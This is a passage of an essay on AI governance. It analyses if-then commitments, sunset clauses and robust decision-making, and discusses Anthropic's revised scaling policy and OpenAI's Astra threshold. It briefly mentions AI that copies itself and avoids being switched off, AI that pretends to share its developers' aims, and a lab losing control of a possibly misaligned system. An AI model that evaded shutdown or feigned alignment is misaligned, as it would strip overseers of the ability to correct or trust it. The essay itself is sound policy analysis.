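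A president who opposes mandatory licensing can still veto whatever Congress passes. If Democrats make AI safety one of their causes, some Republicans who support it now may find reasons to leave, as DeSantis did with sentencing. Watney expects new AI capabilities to "scramble coalitions", but he warns that when one faction becomes too closely identified with an idea, the other side often defines itself by opposing it. If Republicans left a coalition for that reason, the remaining members could blame the latest evidence about AI, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

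## Agreements that say in advance what evidence will change

It is easier to tell why a coalition broke up if its members said beforehand which evidence would change their policy. People who disagree about facts can often do this, because they disagree about whether something will happen. Suppose Ruth expects AI will soon be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and Tom doesn't. They could pass a law requiring strict safeguards for any AI system that tests show can do this.

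People in a moral dispute can rarely write a clause that says what evidence will change their agreement. When they can, the dispute usually includes a factual one. Two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive might agree to ban it if biologists show that lobsters feel pain, but if so, they already agree that causing the pain would be wrong.

FAI's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) describes the planning problem that such clauses could ease. Some people think AI that can do all human cognitive work by itself is coming soon, and others think it is impossible or refuse to take the idea seriously. Rules written for the AI one group expects may make little sense for the AI the other expects, but a conditional law can cover both.

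### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea with METR in 2023, gave an early account of it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it. Karnofsky's main example works like this:

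1. Choose the trigger, which he calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. Choose the safeguards. A developer may release such a model only if determined users reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.
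3. Design the tests. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody can run that, testers use harmless substitutes or simply quiz the model on biology. A model that fails the easy test probably can't do the hard task.
4. Leave a margin, so that the safeguards begin when a model gets close to the trigger.
5. Have outsiders check that the developer ran the tests properly and kept its word.

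Karnofsky thought that people with opposite forecasts could both accept this kind of agreement, because those who expect the capability soon would expect important safeguards soon, and those who don't would expect to pay for little beyond the tests. He didn't think the method suited harms that build up through many small incidents. Tom worries about harms of that kind, so the method couldn't replace the reporting bill.

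Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

### What each side expects to pay

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion. It will prevent $40 billion of expected damage if the dangerous capability appears by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The tests cost $0.1 billion whatever the result. Two parties accept these invented figures and disagree only about how likely the capability is to appear by then. The sceptic gives it a 2% chance and the worried party gives it 50%.

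They can't agree to build the safeguard now. The sceptic expects it to prevent 0.02 × $40 billion, or $0.8 billion of damage, which is far less than it costs. The worried party expects it to prevent $20 billion. But suppose they agree to pay for the tests now, and for the safeguard only if the tests find the capability. Their expected payments, in billions, are

sceptic: 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3

worried party: 0.1 + 0.50 × 10 = 5.1

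| $ billion | Sceptic (2%) | Worried party (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard now: expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Safeguard now: expected benefit after costs | −9.2 | +10 |
| Safeguard if triggered: expected cost | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Safeguard if triggered: expected benefit after costs | +0.5 | +14.9 |

Both parties sign. The sceptic expects to pay for the tests and probably nothing else. The worried party thinks the safeguard is about as likely to be needed as not, and prefers the conditional agreement because it avoids wasting $10 billion if the capability never appears.

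Write t for the cost of the tests, C for the cost of the safeguard and B for the damage it prevents. A party will support the safeguard now if its probability is above C/B, which is 25%. It will support the conditional version if its probability is above

t / (B − C) = 0.1 / 30 ≈ 0.33%

Making the safeguard conditional therefore makes it acceptable to anyone who gives the capability more than about a 1 in 300 chance. Someone who gives it no chance would still refuse to pay for the tests, unless the tests had another use.

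The example also assumes that both parties will want the safeguard once the capability appears, and real sceptics might not. In the adversarial collaboration, Blake expected to be hardly more worried if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. Someone like Blake could be wrong about what AI can do and still see no reason to spend $10 billion. The median sceptic, who would have raised their estimate tenfold, would be a more promising partner. If-then commitments work much better for disputes about what AI will be able to do than for disputes about how dangerous that would be.

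### Why this isn't a bet

The two parties could also bet on the capability. Suppose the sceptic agrees to pay $30 million if it appears by 2030, and the worried party agrees to pay $10 million if it doesn't. The sceptic expects to gain 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 30, or $9.2 million, and the worried party expects to gain $10 million. But the bet favours the sceptic only if the chance is below 25%, and the worried party only if it is higher, so it fails the no-betting test.

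Under the conditional agreement, both sides count a gain of $29.9 billion if the capability appears and a loss of $0.1 billion if it doesn't. Both would have a reason to sign if their shared forecast put the probability of it appearing above 0.33%.

A bet can record how far apart two people are on a factual question, but it doesn't require them to agree on a policy. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect any winnings after the end of the world.

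The November 2025 essay in Asterisk came closer to a conditional agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI within a decade, but they accepted that if someone developed and deployed it by then, the world would not be normal and their own framework would have failed or stopped being useful. So the two camps agreed on what this would mean, even though their forecasts differed.

They didn't say what governments should do in that case, which a conditional law would have to specify. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI came more gradually. So if it arrived, the two camps might still argue about how gradually it had come.

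### Review dates and sunset clauses

People who can't agree on a trigger can sometimes agree on when to look at the evidence again. A review clause requires someone to examine a law by a certain date but leaves it in force. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless legislators renew it. With either clause, the parties don't have to say what evidence would persuade them. Each may be happy to wait because it expects new evidence to move the other's forecast towards its own.

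Marsh suggested that Congress could limit his proposed committee on AGI to two years, during which it would investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare. A sceptic could accept this as a small, temporary expense, while someone who thinks AGI is near could expect the committee to make the case for its renewal.

The choice between the two clauses matters most when the evidence is unclear. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. In 2004, the criminologist Christopher Koper reported to the Justice Department's research agency that the effects of renewing the ban would probably be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban expire that September. If the law had contained only a review clause, the ban would probably have stayed in force on the same evidence, because its opponents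 would have needed the votes to repeal it.

Two parties who expect unclear evidence about AI will argue over which side should win by default. They will also have trouble choosing an expiry date. A law that expires in 2029 would last long enough for them to check the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. If the danger comes in 2031, the law may already have lapsed. The parties could avoid this by adding an if-then commitment to the sunset clause, so that the law is renewed automatically if tests find a stated capability.

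More frequent reviews aren't always better. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the time between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. After the comprehensive rewrite of its policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic also issued three more versions, effective on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Revisions can correct mistakes, but a rival or regulator can't rely much on terms that one side may rewrite every month.

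### Policies that do acceptably on many forecasts

Robust decision-making is another way to avoid having to choose a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with the policies, whereas the usual approach is to start with a forecast and look for the policy that does best on it. They use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the futures where it does badly have in common. Then they revise the policy to cope with those futures and test it again.

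One way to compare policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's result in some future and the best result any available policy would have had in that future. The table gives the regret for the earlier example and adds a new possibility, in which the capability appears but the tests miss it.

| Regret, $ billion | Do nothing | Safeguard if triggered | Safeguard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability never appears | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
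| Capability appears and tests find it | 30 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Capability appears and tests miss it | 30 | 30.1 | 0 |

If the parties consider only the first two rows, the conditional safeguard is easily the most robust option, since neither party could regret it by more than $0.1 billion. When the third row is included, its largest possible regret rises to $30.1 billion, and the unconditional safeguard looks safest, with a largest regret of $10 billion. The sceptic will say that the third future is too unlikely to include, and the worried party will want to include it. People can use this method to agree on a decision without agreeing on probabilities, but they still have to agree on which futures to consider.

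Governments have begun to collect scenarios for this purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, presents five scenarios that differ on six major uncertainties. It leaves out any new British policy so that officials can add one and see what difference it makes. The scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

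In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose policies meant to be useful in most such futures. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding how much to regulate. This would include duties to report information, protected channels for whistleblowers, the ability to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They argue that optimists and pessimists should support building this capacity even if they disagree about how to use it, because it would cost taxpayers some money but hardly burden companies.

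Winter and Bullock also list the assumptions behind their argument. One is that there is a real possibility someone will invent transformative AI within about ten years, and another is that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Tom might reject the first assumption and Ruth the second. Winter and Bullock's proposals therefore cover a wide range of forecasts, but not every one in the dispute.

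### How reliable a conditional agreement has to be

In the worked example, the tests always found the capability, everyone kept the agreement, and the safeguard was ready in time. Let q be the chance that all of this happens if the capability appears. The conditional agreement is then worth this much to the worried party, in billions, if it pays for the safeguard only when all three go well:

0.50 × q × 30 − 0.1

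That is more than the $10 billion it expects from a safeguard now only if q is above about 67%. If there is a 90% chance that the tests work, a 90% chance that the developer then keeps its word, and an 80% chance that the safeguard is ready, q is only about 65%. The agreement is then worth $9.6 billion to the worried party, which should still sign if the alternative is nothing. But if it can find enough other allies to pass the safeguard now, it should do that instead. The events of 2026 give some idea of how high q might be in practice.

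### Disputes over whether a model has reached the trigger

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that a trigger can look precise until a model gets close to it. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, each with its own safeguards. When announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing biology is different from being able to help a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

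In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January and led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine that models would cross a single line early enough for companies to act and clearly enough to persuade governments.

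Whoever sets the trigger has to trade false alarms against missed capabilities. In the worked example, the sceptic expects to gain $0.5 billion. If the tests have a 5% chance of finding a capability that isn't there, false alarms add 0.98 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $0.49 billion, to the sceptic's expected cost, which cancels almost all of that gain. The worried party has more to fear from a test that misses the capability. The two can therefore agree on the principle of a trigger but disagree about the details of the test.

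The measure an agreement relies on may also become unreliable before the agreed threshold is reached. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. If a law had set its trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week, nobody could have shown whether the model had reached it.

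Developers can also change the trigger. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI system's ability to replicate and adapt by itself as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more evaluation and preparation (changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for the stricter safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right, but a similar ability was the best crux that the Forecasting Research Institute found. A worried party that had signed an agreement because of this trigger would have lost the commitment it bargained for.

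*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to the triggers that people would have written in 2020, to stop the triggers from being moved. One example is AI that seems deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, and the post argues that AI has already met this trigger or come close. A sceptic can fairly object that nobody signed these commitments, and that it is easy to choose triggers once you know which ones AI has reached.

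### Withdrawal when the commitment becomes expensive

In the worked example, neither party would want to withdraw if tests found the capability, because the safeguard would prevent four times as much damage as it cost. A company might want to, because it pays for the safeguard, the public gets most of the benefit, and rivals may take its customers while it waits.

Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, before it had reached the higher thresholds. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky added that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected security ready by then without slowing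 down drastically, perhaps for years.

Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays a model depends on its competitors as well as on the model's capabilities. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition applies.

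People who had relied on the old commitment were angry. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected these policies to make one company pause alone. He had hoped they would lead to regulation, and had warned in his Carnegie Endowment article that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

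The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they would still rather have a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also describe a problem with the old policy that applies to any trigger a company judges for itself. The company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would force the company to stop.

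On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

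Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its protections against harmful cyber actions as much stronger. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got access first and paying customers were to follow within days, while the most powerful cyber capabilities remained restricted to a small group of trusted testers.

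OpenAI's 2024 framework ruled out further development of a model that still scored "Critical" after safeguards. The release of Astra doesn't necessarily conflict with that rule, because OpenAI could argue that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. But OpenAI made that judgement about its own product. The release would have disappointed someone who supported the framework because they thought "Critical" meant "stop", while pleasing a sceptic who wanted the product with better safeguards.

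I suspect companies mostly keep the commitments that don't hurt their business too much. Anthropic put its stricter biology safeguards in place before it was sure it needed them, and OpenAI declared a threshold that still let it release the model. Two companies are too few to establish this, but their incentives would lead you to expect it.

A law would stop domestic rivals from carrying on, but legislators can also back out of a commitment. In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the automatic cuts would have been very large.

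### Evidence that comes too late

A trigger is useful only if people see it in time to act. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with biology, but found that such studies take so long that companies have replaced the tested models with more powerful ones by the time the studies finish.

Some people want to use triggers for much bigger decisions. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* recommends that governments agree on a framework now because another breakthrough could produce AGI after a few months of training. It also cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared worrying about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". In principle, LeCun could sign a conditional treaty, since he would expect it never to take effect. But *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* records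 the objection that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there.

A bigger margin would help, but it would also cause more false alarms, so the sceptic would want something in return. The parties might more easily agree to prepare the safeguard in advance. Marsh wants the US government to pay for equipment that would let data centres run approved AI models but not train new ones, and to test it in small data centres. Most data centres would install it only if the US and China made a deal. In the worked example, if preparation cost another $0.2 billion, the sceptic's expected gain would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.3 billion, so it would still sign. It would refuse if preparation cost more than $0.5 billion.

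Some safeguards may not be possible on any terms that a sceptic would accept. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model as "currently not possible". A commitment that requires this level of security when a model reaches some threshold in effect requires the developer to stop, and both parties should know this before they sign.

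### Proposals that fail in a particular scenario

A policy can look sensible under every forecast because nobody has worked through its effects under any of them. AI Futures' *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals stop looking sensible when someone writes down, step by step, how they would make things go better.

Its example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. Most people could support this whatever they expect from AI. But suppose it is 2027, and a leading American company is using an AI system that makes its research 50 times faster and might be misaligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it carries on, but stopping would give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it is hard to see how that threat would help now.

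Marsh has a related worry about policies whose effects could be good or bad. He isn't sure whether to support export controls on advanced chips, because they may give the US more time to spend on safety but may also make it less willing to agree to a slowdown. Averaging over many futures wouldn't remove this doubt, because the answer depends on how much each country wants a deal.

A policy can be worth having even if it doesn't help in every future. If liability prevents enough ordinary harm to justify its cost, Tom has good reason to support it, even though it would be useless in Ruth's worst case. AI Futures accepts that a modest policy may be valuable as part of a larger package, and that people can dispute whether a scenario is plausible. It also warns that someone who writes a vivid scenario may come to believe in it too much, and should look for policies that would work in many other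 futures.

Robust decision-making already includes a search for futures in which a policy fails, so it can incorporate much of this criticism. Scenario writers can find problems that a computer model would miss, such as a government having every reason to cheat. When the AI Futures team wrote a scenario in which the US and China agreed to pause, they noticed that neither country could check that the other had stopped, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it at an earlier point in the story, and changed their policy priorities to match.

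Voluntary if-then commitments fare badly under the same scrutiny. With a rival two months behind, the American company in the scenario would have the same reason to carry on that Anthropic gave for dropping its pause. A law that bound only American companies wouldn't remove that reason, because the rival is in China. For the commitment to hold, the two governments would need a way to check on each other before either company reached the trigger, which is why Marsh wants the US to start a register of advanced chips now.
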